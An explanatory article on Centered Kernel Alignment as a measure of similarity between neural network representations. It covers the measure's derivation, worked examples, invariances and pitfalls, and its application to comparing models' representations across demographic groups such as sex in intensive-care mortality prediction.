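# Centered Kernel Alignment for Comparing Neural Representations Across Demographic Groups

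## What a representation is and why groups are compared

Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similarly two neural networks, or two layers of one network, arrange the same set of examples. A score of 1 means the arrangements match apart from shifts, rotations and overall size, and a score near 0 means they have almost nothing in common. Researchers usually compute CKA over a whole dataset, but they can also compute it separately for women and men, or for patients of different ages or ethnicities. The separate scores show whether two models' representations are more alike for some groups than for others.

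### Layers, activations and the representation

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum and passes the results on. Each sum belongs to one unit, or neuron, and the unit's result for a given input is its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives useful outputs.

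For example, in *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness*, Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to predict whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. Its input is a grid of 48 time steps by 76 channels, built from 17 clinical variables, such as heart rate and oxygen saturation, over the first 48 hours of the stay. Three convolutional layers slide 32, 64 and 96 filters, respectively, along the time axis. A pooling step then keeps the largest response from each of the last layer's 96 filters, reducing each stay to 96 numbers. Two more layers, of 128 and 2 units, turn those numbers into a prediction.

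If 1,000 stays are run through the network, the layer's 96 numbers for each stay form a table of 1,000 rows and 96 columns. This table is the layer's representation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as a matrix with one row per example and one column per unit. Here, each row is the network's internal description of one patient, and each column is one unit's activation across all patients. Other layers have representations too, some of them much wider. A convolutional filter gives a number at each point in time, and researchers can flatten these numbers into one long row per patient. If the first layer kept all 48 time steps, its 32 filters would fill 1,536 columns.

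### Why two representations are hard to compare

Suppose two hospitals train this network on the same data from different random starting weights. The two networks' outputs are easy to compare, because the output for "died" means the same thing in both. The 96 columns have no fixed meanings, so a given column may not represent the same thing in both networks. In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) name three obstacles to comparing representations: they are distributed over many units, may be misaligned, and have many dimensions.

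Misalignment comes from a symmetry in the network's design. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that the random starting weights of an ordinary layer determine which unit takes on which feature. A unit that responds to falling blood pressure may therefore be number 7 in one hospital's network and number 61 in the other's. Subtracting one table from the other would then give a large difference even though the two networks do the same thing. Engineers can break the symmetry, for instance by fixing some weights in advance, but the paper shows that units can still be nearly interchangeable if the inputs vary in only a few directions.

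Reordering the columns is not enough to match two networks. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared four image-recognition networks with the same design and almost the same accuracy (58.65 to 58.84 percent). For each unit in one network, they found the unit in another whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst had correlations near 0.3, so some units had no real counterpart. One explanation they offer is that one network might use six units to cover the range of human faces where another uses five. The two networks would then hold much the same information, but one-to-one pairing would leave one unit unmatched.

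*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) extended the comparison from single units to sets of units that can reproduce one another through weighted sums, and found that even these matching sets were very small in intermediate layers. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues cut two trained networks at the same layer and joined the front of one to the back of the other through a single linear map with an added constant. The joined network often performed almost as well as the original. The two findings are compatible because the 2018 search required activations to match closely, whereas the joined network only had to still perform its task. Both suggest comparing whole layers rather than single units.

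One way to compare representations is to allow any linear recombination of their columns first. Canonical correlation analysis, a classical statistical method, does this, but it fails when the number of dimensions is large. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a measure which ignores every invertible linear recombination gives the same score to all full-rank representations with at least as many columns as examples. With 100 patients and 1,536 columns, such a recombination can turn any full-rank arrangement of the 100 points into any other. Demographic comparisons reach this limit early because splitting a dataset by group reduces the number of rows but not the number of columns.

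### Protected attributes and group fairness

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex, race or age, for which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. The intensive-care records include age, gender, ethnicity, religion, language and type of insurance, which researchers use as a proxy for socioeconomic status. A group is the set of examples that share one value of an attribute.

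A performance gap is the difference in a model's accuracy measure between two groups. For the mortality model, that measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A version of the model trained only on labeled data had an AUC of 0.855 for men and 0.821 for women, a gap of 0.034, though the confidence intervals overlap. Other gaps in medicine are far wider. For example, Yfantidou and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kamulegeya and colleagues in which networks that classify skin lesions had about half their original diagnostic accuracy on Black patients.

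A model can have the same AUC for two groups and still make different errors on them, so researchers also use group fairness measures. Each measure requires a different quantity to be equal across groups.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | In the mortality example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The rate of positive predictions | The model flags the same share of men and women as likely to die |
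| Equalized odds | The true positive rate and the false positive rate | The model flags the same share of men and women among those who die, and again among those who survive |
| Equal opportunity | The true positive rate | The model flags the same share of men and women among those who die |
| Error rate ratio | The share of all predictions that are wrong | The model is wrong equally often about men and women |

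Demographic parity and equalized odds can conflict. If men in a unit die at a higher rate than women, a model that predicts every patient's outcome correctly will flag a larger share of men, which satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity. Choosing between the two measures requires an assumption about whether the groups really differ. Yfantidou and colleagues connect demographic parity with the assumption that groups do not really differ in the predicted outcome, and equalized odds with the assumption that the data reflect real differences.

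Researchers often report such measures as ratios, with 1 as parity. The workshop paper *Evaluating Fairness in Self-supervised and Supervised Models for Sequential Data* (Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues, 2024) used the error rate ratio and counted values from 0.8 to 1.25 as fair. The paper describes this ratio as requiring equal false positive and false negative rates, but the formula adds the two kinds of error together, so a model could miss deaths among women, raise false alarms about men, and still score exactly 1.

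### Supervised and self-supervised training

In supervised training, every example has a label, here "died" or "survived", and training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels. Self-supervised training starts without labels. SimCLR, the method that Yfantidou and colleagues adapted to clinical records, makes two altered copies of each record by rescaling or inverting the signals, then trains the network to place copies of the same record close together and copies of different records far apart. Engineers usually then fine-tune the network on labeled data, sometimes with some of its weights frozen.

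The difference matters for fairness because people produce many labels, and people can be biased. Yfantidou and colleagues hypothesized that a self-supervised model would be less biased, since labels shape only part of its training. They add that unlabeled data can also be biased and that fine-tuning can amplify this bias. In the mortality example, the label is a recorded event rather than a person's judgment, so it is less likely to be the source of bias. Bias could still enter through unequal care before death or through less complete records for some patients.

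### Why look inside a model

A hospital can score any model's outputs by group without examining the model's internals, and for many decisions that is enough. But those scores cover only one task. A new model could also use the 96 numbers that describe a patient to predict length of stay, for example, and equal error rates in predicting deaths don't guarantee equal error rates in the new predictions. The problem matters more for self-supervised models, because engineers build them largely for reuse.

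Output scores also don't show where in the network a difference arises. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, list locating differences among the main reasons for comparing internal representations, which researchers do in cognitive science and neuroscience as well as machine learning. Grigg and colleagues, for example, trained the same image network on ten classes of pictures, once with labels and once with SimCLR, and used CKA to compare the two versions layer by layer. The representations were similar through the early and middle layers but diverged quickly in the last few, where the supervised network fitted itself to the ten classes and the SimCLR network grew insensitive to the image alterations used in its training.

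For a fairness study, the same tool could show whether a supervised and a self-supervised model start to represent women's records differently in the first layer or only near the output. Klabunde and colleagues point out that when two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But two models can also reach the same outputs through dissimilar representations. A low similarity score for women therefore does not establish that either model serves women worse, and it cannot identify which one does if there is a problem. Researchers can use the score to decide which layers to examine, but they still need the output scores for each group to interpret what they find.

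### From the RV coefficient to demographic groups

The calculation behind CKA dates from the 1970s, when statisticians wanted to compare two tables of different measurements taken on the same individuals. Yves Escoufier introduced the RV coefficient for this purpose in 1970 and 1973. Robert and Escoufier (1976) then showed, in *A Unifying Tool for Linear Multivariate Statistical Methods*, that the coefficient measures how similar two configurations of points are, and that principal components, discriminant analysis and several other classical methods amount to maximizing it.

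*Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013) explains that two sets of variables are related if the individuals occupy similar relative positions in both. One of its examples has 43 brain tumors, with 356 measurements of gene expression and 76 measurements of the genome. The columns in the two tables don't correspond, but the tumors are the same. An analyst can therefore use each set of measurements to build a 43-by-43 table of similarities between tumors, called a Gram matrix, and compare the two matrices. The same approach works for layers from two networks, with patients in place of tumors and each layer's units in place of the measurements. The units don't need to be aligned, because the rows and columns of each Gram matrix represent patients rather than units.

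Machine learning researchers arrived at nearly the same construction while working on a different problem. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two examples, and some learning methods work entirely from these scores, so they depend on a good choice of kernel. *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, published in 2001 by Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, proposed judging a kernel by the alignment between its Gram matrix and an ideal one, which holds +1 for every pair of examples with the same label and −1 for every other pair. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, each read as one long list of numbers.

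The "centered" in CKA came later. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, showed that the 2001 measure could fail on very easy problems. In their example, all points with one label share one position, all points with the other label share another, and the kernel adds a constant to every similarity score. With equal numbers of each label, the uncentered alignment is only about 0.71, although the kernel separates the labels perfectly. Subtracting the average position first raises it to 1. On one benchmark of real data, the uncentered measure correlated at −0.45 with the kernels' accuracy, while the centered measure correlated at 0.95.

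These lines of work developed with little contact. Josse and Holmes remark that the literature on kernel measures of dependence seems to have overlooked the RV coefficient. That literature includes the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which CKA normalizes. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues applied centered alignment to the layers of neural networks and noted that CKA is equivalent to the RV coefficient when the similarity between examples is a plain inner product.

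Their comparisons pooled all the examples in a dataset. In 2024, Yfantidou and colleagues extended CKA to demographic groups by conditioning it on protected attributes in a workshop paper on intensive-care records. They kept only the rows of patients who shared one value of an attribute, then computed the similarity between a supervised and a self-supervised model on those rows.

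## How CKA is calculated and what it ignores

CKA compares two tables of activations, one from each model, with the same patients in their rows. It subtracts each unit's average, builds a Gram matrix for each model, combines the two matrices into one number, and rescales that number so that it can't exceed 1. The calculation is the same whether the rows hold every patient in a dataset or only the women.

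### Four patients, two models

Suppose two networks, A and B, each have a layer with two units, and an analyst runs the same four patients through both.

| Patient | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The analyst first subtracts each column's mean. The means are 3 and 2 for A's units and 2 and 2 for B's. This puts patients 1 to 4 at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in A, and at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in B. When plotted, A's points form a diamond twice as long as it is wide, and B's form a square. In both plots, patient 1 is opposite patient 2, and patient 3 is opposite patient 4.

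Each entry of a Gram matrix is the inner product of two patients' values, calculated by multiplying the values unit by unit and adding the products. For patients 1 and 2 in A, this gives 2 × (−2) + 0 × 0 = −4. A positive entry means that two patients differ from the average in similar ways, and a negative entry means that they differ in opposite ways. Each matrix has 16 entries but only a few distinct values.

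| Entries | How many | In A | In B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients 1 and 2, each with itself | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Patient 1 with patient 2 | 2 | −4 | −2 | 8 |
| Patients 3 and 4, each with itself | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patient 3 with patient 4 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| All other pairs | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 16 products add up to 40. Dividing by (n − 1)², where n is the number of patients, gives the HSIC, here 40/9 or about 4.4. It has no fixed upper limit and depends on the units of measurement, so doubling all of B's activations would quadruple it. CKA therefore divides it by the square root of the product of A's HSIC with itself and B's HSIC with itself. The corresponding sums are 68 for A and 32 for B, and the nines cancel, so CKA is 40/√(68 × 32), or 0.857. The same patients are opposites in both models, but the distances between them differ.

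Without the first step, the score would be 0.987. All the raw activations are positive, so every patient looks somewhat like every other in both models, and this common offset obscures the difference between the diamond and the square. An offset in only one of the two matrices can instead lower the score, as in the example by Cortes and colleagues. When an analyst keeps only one group's rows, the averages subtracted are that group's own.

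### The kernel form and the linear form

For any kernel, let K be the Gram matrix of the first model and L that of the second. The general formulas, as Kornblith and colleagues give them, are:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

Here "tr" is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and H is the centering matrix, which has 1 − 1/n on its diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. Multiplying a Gram matrix by H on both sides subtracts the mean of each row and column and adds back the overall mean. This is equivalent to subtracting the average position from every example before taking inner products, as Alvarez (2026) explains in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. Centering leaves the distances between examples unchanged. Some texts, including the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation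 Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), omit the division by (n − 1)², but this does not affect CKA.

If the kernel is the plain inner product, there is a shorter formula. Let X and Y be the two centered tables, with examples in rows and units in columns:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The superscript T swaps a table's rows and columns, and the double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. XᵀY has one entry for each pair of units, one from the first model and one from the second. In the example, A's first unit has a cross-product of 4 with each of B's units, and A's second unit has cross-products of 2 and −2. Their squares sum to 16 + 16 + 4 + 4 = 40, the same total as before.

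The two totals always match because both add up the same products in a different order. Each product multiplies four activations, X(i,a)X(j,a)Y(i,b)Y(j,b), where i and j are patients, a is a unit in the first model and b is a unit in the second. The total is the sum of this product over every choice of patients and units. Summing over the units first gives the entry-by-entry product of the two Gram matrices, while summing over the patients first gives the squared entries of XᵀY. Therefore tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖XᵀY‖².

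The score therefore measures both how far the models agree about the similarity of patients and how strongly the units of one model vary together with the units of the other. An analyst can use whichever of the two forms takes less computation. For 1,000 patients and layers of 96 and 128 units, each Gram matrix has a million entries, while XᵀY has 12,288. For 100 patients and two layers of 1,536 units, the Gram matrices are much smaller than XᵀY.

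Arthur Gretton and colleagues proposed HSIC in 2005 as a statistical test of whether two sets of variables are independent. With some kernels, including the Gaussian one described below, an HSIC of zero in the whole population implies independence. With the plain inner product, it implies only that no unit in one model is linearly correlated with any unit in the other. All of these formulas work on a sample of examples, and *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. This bias matters most when a group is small.

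### Why misaligned units don't matter

Rotating network A's two axes by about 53 degrees gives network C, which imitates misaligned units. The patients are now at (1.2, 1.6), (−1.2, −1.6), (−0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). None of these numbers match A's, and pairing single units would find only a partial match. Ignoring sign, A's first unit has a correlation of 0.94 with its best counterpart in C, and A's second unit reaches only 0.55. But every entry of the Gram matrix is unchanged, including the inner products of patients 1 and 2 (−4) and patients 3 and 4 (−1), so CKA between A and C is 68/68, or exactly 1.

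The same holds for any orthogonal transformation, meaning any rotation or reflection of the axes. If Q is such a transformation, QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so the Gram matrix of XQ is XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Reordering the units is a special case. Conversely, two sets of points with the same Gram matrix must be related by an orthogonal transformation, as Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) note in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*. A linear CKA of exactly 1 therefore means that the two arrangements of these examples have the same shape and can differ only in position, orientation and overall size.

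The two layers can also differ in width, such as 96 and 128 units, because each Gram matrix still has one row and one column per patient.

Each row must describe the same patient in both tables. If the analyst compares A with a copy of itself in which patients 2 and 3 have swapped rows, the score falls from 1 to 0.37. This form of CKA therefore can't compare a table of women's records with one of men's records, even if both have the same number of rows.

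The table below sets linear CKA beside canonical correlation analysis, the older method that also allows the units of each model to mix.

| Change to one model's table | Linear CKA | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to one unit | Same | Same |
| Reorder the units | Same | Same |
| Rotate or reflect the axes | Same | Same |
| Multiply all units by the same factor | Same | Same |
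| Stretch one unit and not the others | Usually changes | Same |
| Apply any other invertible linear map | Usually changes | Same |
| Reorder the patients | Usually changes | Usually changes |

### Why CKA doesn't ignore every linear map

Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of the first model's units and a weighted sum of the second model's units that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The average of these correlations, or of their squares, is a similarity score. Apart from constants, B's first unit is half of A's first unit plus all of A's second, and B's second unit is half of A's first unit minus all of A's second. Each network's activations therefore determine the other's exactly, so networks A and B get a score of 1.

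There is a good argument for counting A and B as the same. The next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums, so if an invertible map distorts a layer's activations, a matching change to the next layer's weights can undo the distortion and keep the network's output the same. Researchers who introduced a variant of canonical correlation analysis for neural networks in 2017 argued on these grounds that a similarity measure should ignore all such maps.

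But a measure that ignores every such map cannot distinguish between layers when they have many units and there are few examples, as Kornblith and colleagues proved. For example, three patients represented by two units form a triangle. Stretching, shearing and shifting can turn any triangle into any other, provided that neither is flat, so a measure that ignores those changes must give every pair of models the same score. Suppose one model places patients 1 and 2 close together and patient 3 far away, while the other places patients 1 and 3 close together and patient 2 far away. Canonical correlation analysis still gives 1, whereas linear CKA approaches 0.25 as the triangles get thinner.

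The general proof works the same way. If X has n rows, at least n columns and full rank, one can add rows until it becomes a square, invertible matrix, and do the same with Y. Multiplying the inverse of the extended X by the extended Y gives an invertible map that turns X into Y. Centering lowers the limit from n units to n − 1, which is why two units were already too many for three patients.

They also argue that the scale of a direction carries information. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, first fits the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs changes what a network learns if training stops early. Networks trained from different random starts also end up with similar directions of greatest variation, which would be surprising if scale were arbitrary. Both points support a measure that takes some account of scale, but they don't show that every difference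 of scale between two networks is meaningful.

### A few strong directions can decide the score

The principal components of a representation are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the examples vary along them. Let λᵢ be the amount of variation along the first model's i-th component, and uᵢ the examples' positions along it, rescaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same quantities for the second model. Linear CKA then equals:

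Σ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σ λᵢ² × √Σ μⱼ²)

CKA weights each overlap (uᵢ · vⱼ)² by the strength of both directions. Canonical correlation analysis, in its squared form, adds up the same overlaps without these weights and divides by the number of components in the smaller model.

In network A, the long axis of the diamond has a λ of 8 and the short axis a λ of 2, so the long axis accounts for 80 percent of the variation. But CKA depends on the squares, 64 and 4, and the long axis accounts for 94 percent of their sum. Suppose network D keeps A's long axis but replaces the short one with an unrelated direction of equal strength. D then places patients 3 and 4 at the same point, yet its CKA with A is still 64/68, or 0.94. If D had instead kept the short axis and replaced the long one in the same way, the score would be 0.06.

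Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived this dependence on squared variance and checked it on recordings from monkeys' brains. When they replaced one principal component at a time with random noise of the same variance, CKA fell along the predicted curve in five datasets. They also started from pure noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its CKA with the recordings. The strongest component appeared in the adjusted data first, and the weaker ones appeared only at high scores. In one dataset, where the monkeys had to attend to either the color or the motion of dots, the adjusted data came close to a CKA of 1, but a decoder still identified the task less accurately from them than from the real recordings.

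They compared CKA with a Procrustes measure, which rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible. Weaker components appeared at much lower scores with the Procrustes measure. In the dataset where they mapped the possible combinations of the two scores, a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA score, but a high CKA score did not imply a high Procrustes score.

The same could happen with clinical records. If the strongest direction in both models represents how ill a patient is overall, the models could have a high CKA and still differ in a weaker direction that separates, for example, two ways a heart attack can present. Whether this difference matters depends on what the later layers use, which variance predicts poorly. Csiszárik and colleagues narrowed the linear map between their joined networks to 4, 8 or 16 directions. Maps trained on the networks' task gave better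 accuracy than maps chosen to reproduce as much of the second network's activations as possible, so the most useful directions were not always the strongest.

Strong directions that carry no useful information cause the opposite error, a low score for representations that share the same signal. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that if one of two otherwise identical representations also contains strong noise spread over many units, the score falls to at most about √(k/P). Here k is the number of directions the original signal occupies and P is the number of examples. For 10 directions and 1,000 examples, that limit is about 0.1.

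### Linear and Gaussian kernels

Kornblith and colleagues also tested the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, or Gaussian kernel, which turns the distance d between two examples into a similarity of exp(−d²/2σ²). The similarity is 1 when d is 0 and falls toward 0 as d grows. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls, and the researchers set it to a fraction of the median distance between examples. Unlike a fixed bandwidth, this keeps the CKA score unchanged when all activations are multiplied by the same factor.

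In practice, the kernels differ in how they treat large distances. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis*, points out that the Gaussian kernel's values level off as distance grows. Once two patients are several bandwidths apart, moving them further apart barely changes the kernel value. A narrow Gaussian kernel therefore emphasizes which examples are close neighbors, whereas the linear kernel gives most weight to examples far from the average.

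The bandwidth can change the score considerably. For the diamond and the square, linear CKA is 0.857, while a Gaussian kernel gives 0.92 when σ equals the median distance and practically 1 when σ is a fifth of the median. At the narrower bandwidth, each patient resembles only itself in both models, so the two Gram matrices are almost identical. A high Gaussian score can therefore mean that the bandwidth was too narrow to capture any similarity between examples.

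At the other extreme, when σ is large, the Gaussian score approaches the linear one, as Alvarez proved in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*. For large σ, exp(−d²/2σ²) is close to 1 − d²/2σ². Centering removes the constant 1 and turns the squared distances into a table proportional to the centered inner products. The gap between the two scores shrinks with the square of ρ/σ, where σ is in units of the median distance and ρ, which Alvarez calls eccentricity, is the largest distance divided by the median. A single patient with extreme activations raises ρ, so a dataset with outliers needs a larger σ before the two scores agree.

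Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments and used the linear one by default. When they matched layers across image networks, bandwidths of 0.4 and 0.8 times the median did as well as the linear kernel, and 0.2 did worse. The linear kernel also has no bandwidth to choose, and the worked examples and results below use it.

### The same information with a low score

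If CKA responds to scale, two networks can hold the same information and still get a low score. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that this score can be arbitrarily low. The title refers to the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve hard tasks should resemble one another. The paper proves versions of this idea for networks without redundant units, but finds that CKA in its ordinary form would not detect the resemblance.

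Their counterexample uses two independent features with equal variance across the examples. The first network has M units that all compute feature 1 and a single unit that computes feature 2. The second network has one unit for feature 1 and M units for feature 2. Each network divides the outgoing weight of the repeated feature equally among its copies, so the next layer receives the same input in both and the two networks compute the same function. An invertible linear map also turns either representation into the other. Yet linear CKA between them is 2M/(M² + 1), because feature 1 dominates the first network's Gram matrix and feature 2 dominates the second's.

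| Copies of the repeated feature (M) | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

Rescaling units can produce the same effect as copying them. In a network whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, an engineer can double a unit's activation and halve its outgoing weights without affecting the output. The proposed fix merges duplicate units and puts the remaining ones on a common scale before computing CKA. The corrected score is 1 whenever the two networks match linearly at two successive layers and meet the theorem's other conditions. But applying the fix to a real network requires identifying redundant units, which the ordinary formula doesn't require.

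Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth reached a similar conclusion without duplicating anything. Their toy model has four units that respond to angles on a circle, each covering half of it, with evenly spaced preferred angles. Shifting all the preferred angles equally loses no information, since a linear readout can still recover the angle perfectly. But a 45-degree shift changes the Gram matrix of four test angles enough to lower linear CKA between the two versions to about 0.82.

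Both results show what is possible, but trained networks may rarely come near these extremes. When Csiszárik and colleagues joined two networks, CKA between the mapped activations and the second network's own activations averaged 0.92 for one design and 0.88 for another. But when they inserted a linear map into a single network and trained the map to lower CKA with the original activations while preserving accuracy, CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed.

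High scores are more informative. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if linear CKA is close enough to 1, one rotation and one rescaling bring the two sets of activations close together. This is compatible with the finding of Cloos and colleagues, because "close" refers to the total variation, and a direction with little variation can be missing without adding much error. The guarantee weakens quickly as the score falls, because in the general case the bound on the error grows with the fourth root of the score's distance from 1. For a score of 0.99, that root is 0.32. Yamins and Nayebi also write that "low raw CKA by itself proves little."

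When an analyst computes CKA separately by group, the scores can differ even if the two networks give identical outputs for every patient and carry the same information about both groups. In the counterexample with M = 3, if both features vary equally among women, the score for women is 0.60. If only feature 1 varies among men, centering the columns removes feature 2, so the two Gram matrices become proportional and the score for men is 1.

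## Restricting CKA to a demographic group

An analyst who asks whether neural networks represent women and men differently could have at least three calculations in mind. One compares two models on women's records and then on men's. Another compares women's records with men's within a single model. A third measures how much a representation depends on sex.

| Question | What the two tables hold | What a high score means |
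|---|---|---|
| Do two models arrange one group's examples alike? | The same women's records in model A and in model B | The models agree about how women differ from one another |
| Does one model arrange two groups alike? | Paired women's and men's inputs, both in model A | The model relates women to one another as it relates their male counterparts |
| Does a representation depend on the group? | Everyone's records in model A, and everyone's group label | A patient's position in the representation gives away the group |

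### Two models on one group's examples

Yfantidou and colleagues defined conditioned CKA by adding a subscript to the linear formula:

CKA(v) = ‖HᵥᵀJᵥ‖² / (‖HᵥᵀHᵥ‖ × ‖JᵥᵀJᵥ‖)

H holds the self-supervised model's activations, and J holds the supervised model's. The subscript v means that only the rows for examples whose protected attribute has the value v, such as "female", are included. The analyst repeats the calculation for each value, which gives two scores for sex and five for insurance type in these data. Both models keep the weights they learned from all patients, and only the examples used in the calculation change.

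Conditioned CKA compares two models within one group at a time. If the score is 0.9 for women and 0.5 for men, the models agree more closely about how women differ from one another than about how men do. The formula never compares a woman's record with a man's, so the models could produce these scores whether they mix the sexes together or keep them far apart.

A gap between two conditioned scores is also weak evidence of a demographic difference, because almost any change of examples changes the CKA between the same two models. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Similarity varied little across datasets for pairs of models with very high or very low average similarity, but varied a lot for pairs in the middle. The least stable pairs mainly involved supervised models. An analyst who finds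 a gap between women and men therefore needs to compare it with the gaps produced by other ways of splitting the patients, such as by hospital ward.

The paper tested whether the model pairs that were more alike on one dataset were also more alike on another. This ordering was more consistent for self-supervised models than for supervised classifiers or models trained on images with text. An analyst with several models could run the same test on data from women and data from men instead of relying on a single pair of models.

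CKA can also compare networks trained on different groups. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GeHirNet*, trained one network to tell six diseases apart in women's voices and another to do so in men's, then computed CKA between the two. They found high scores in the shallow layers and low scores in the deep ones, and concluded that shallow layers extract features common to both sexes while deep layers extract gender-specific ones.

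That conclusion needs more support. Both networks must process the same recordings for CKA to apply, but the paper does not specify whether these came from women, men or both. It also has no control, such as two networks trained on the same sex from different random starts. The networks' training also differed in ways other than sex. COVID-19 accounted for 37 percent of the men's disease recordings and 21 percent of the women's, while dysphonia accounted for 21 percent of the men's and 33 percent of the women's. The two networks also had different training settings, such as batch size or learning rate.

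### Two groups inside one model

Ordinary CKA requires matching rows, so it is undefined for a table of women's records and a table of men's. To use it, the analyst has to find a pairing that gives each row the same meaning in both tables.

One solution is to pair class averages. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) studied why CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, sometimes fails on familiar objects drawn in another style. Their images came in six styles, including photographs, sketches, paintings and rough doodles from the Quickdraw dataset. For each style, they averaged the representations of all images in a class, which gave one row per class. They could then pair the row for sketched dogs with the row for painted dogs.

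Quickdraw had the lowest CKA with the other styles, and the gap was wider for classes whose doodles were missing from the training data. The same model correctly classified 46.2 percent of doodles from classes whose doodles it had trained on, and 0.7 percent from classes whose doodles it hadn't. The low CKA coincided with a classification failure, but one unusual style isn't enough evidence that low scores generally predict failures.

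In a hospital dataset, each row could be a diagnosis, with the average representation of women with pneumonia paired with that of men with pneumonia. A high score would mean that the model relates diagnoses to one another similarly for both sexes. It would not measure how much the representations vary among patients with the same diagnosis.

The method also needs many classes. With only two, such as "died" and "survived", ordinary CKA is exactly 1 whenever the two averages differ. Centering puts the averages at equal distances on opposite sides of their midpoint, so every Gram matrix is a multiple of the same two-by-two matrix. Kempf and colleagues used an HSIC estimator that corrects for small samples and is defined only for four or more classes.

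The other solution is counterfactual pairing, in which matching rows of the two tables hold versions of one input that differ only in the attribute. This is easiest with text. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used pairs of prompts about credit decisions that shared every relevant fact and differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or white people. Row 12 in both tables could then be the same applicant under two names.

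The paper measured the average difference between the two versions at each layer instead of computing CKA. CKA discards this average, so if changing the name moved every applicant's representation by the same distance in the same direction, CKA would be 1 regardless of the distance. CKA measures whether the name changes the representations' positions relative to one another. An analyst with paired prompts can calculate both the average difference and CKA.

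Other researchers have applied CKA to paired inputs that differ in language or wording. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) gave one model the same inputs in two languages, so each row corresponded to one meaning. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) expressed the same abstract rules in two vocabularies with no words in common. A high score between the two vocabularies indicates that the model organizes its inputs by rule rather than by wording.

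The multilingual study also measured the overlap between two languages' 64 most active units, because CKA does not depend on which units are active. In one model, MetaCLIP-2, the overlap was 0.229 between languages with plentiful training data and 0.160 when one of the languages had little.

Clinical records are much harder to pair. Changing "female" to "male" in a woman's record doesn't change her heart rate, laboratory results or treatment, which might have been different for a man with the same illness. *Debiasing representations by removing unwanted variation due to protected attributes* (2018) requires only "homogeneous subgroups", sets of examples whose representations vary mostly because of the attribute, such as the words "waiter" and "waitress". Such subgroups are still hard to find for people. In the paper's example of predicting whether defendants will reoffend, an ideal subgroup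 would contain people of different races with the same true propensity to commit a crime, but the data don't record that propensity.

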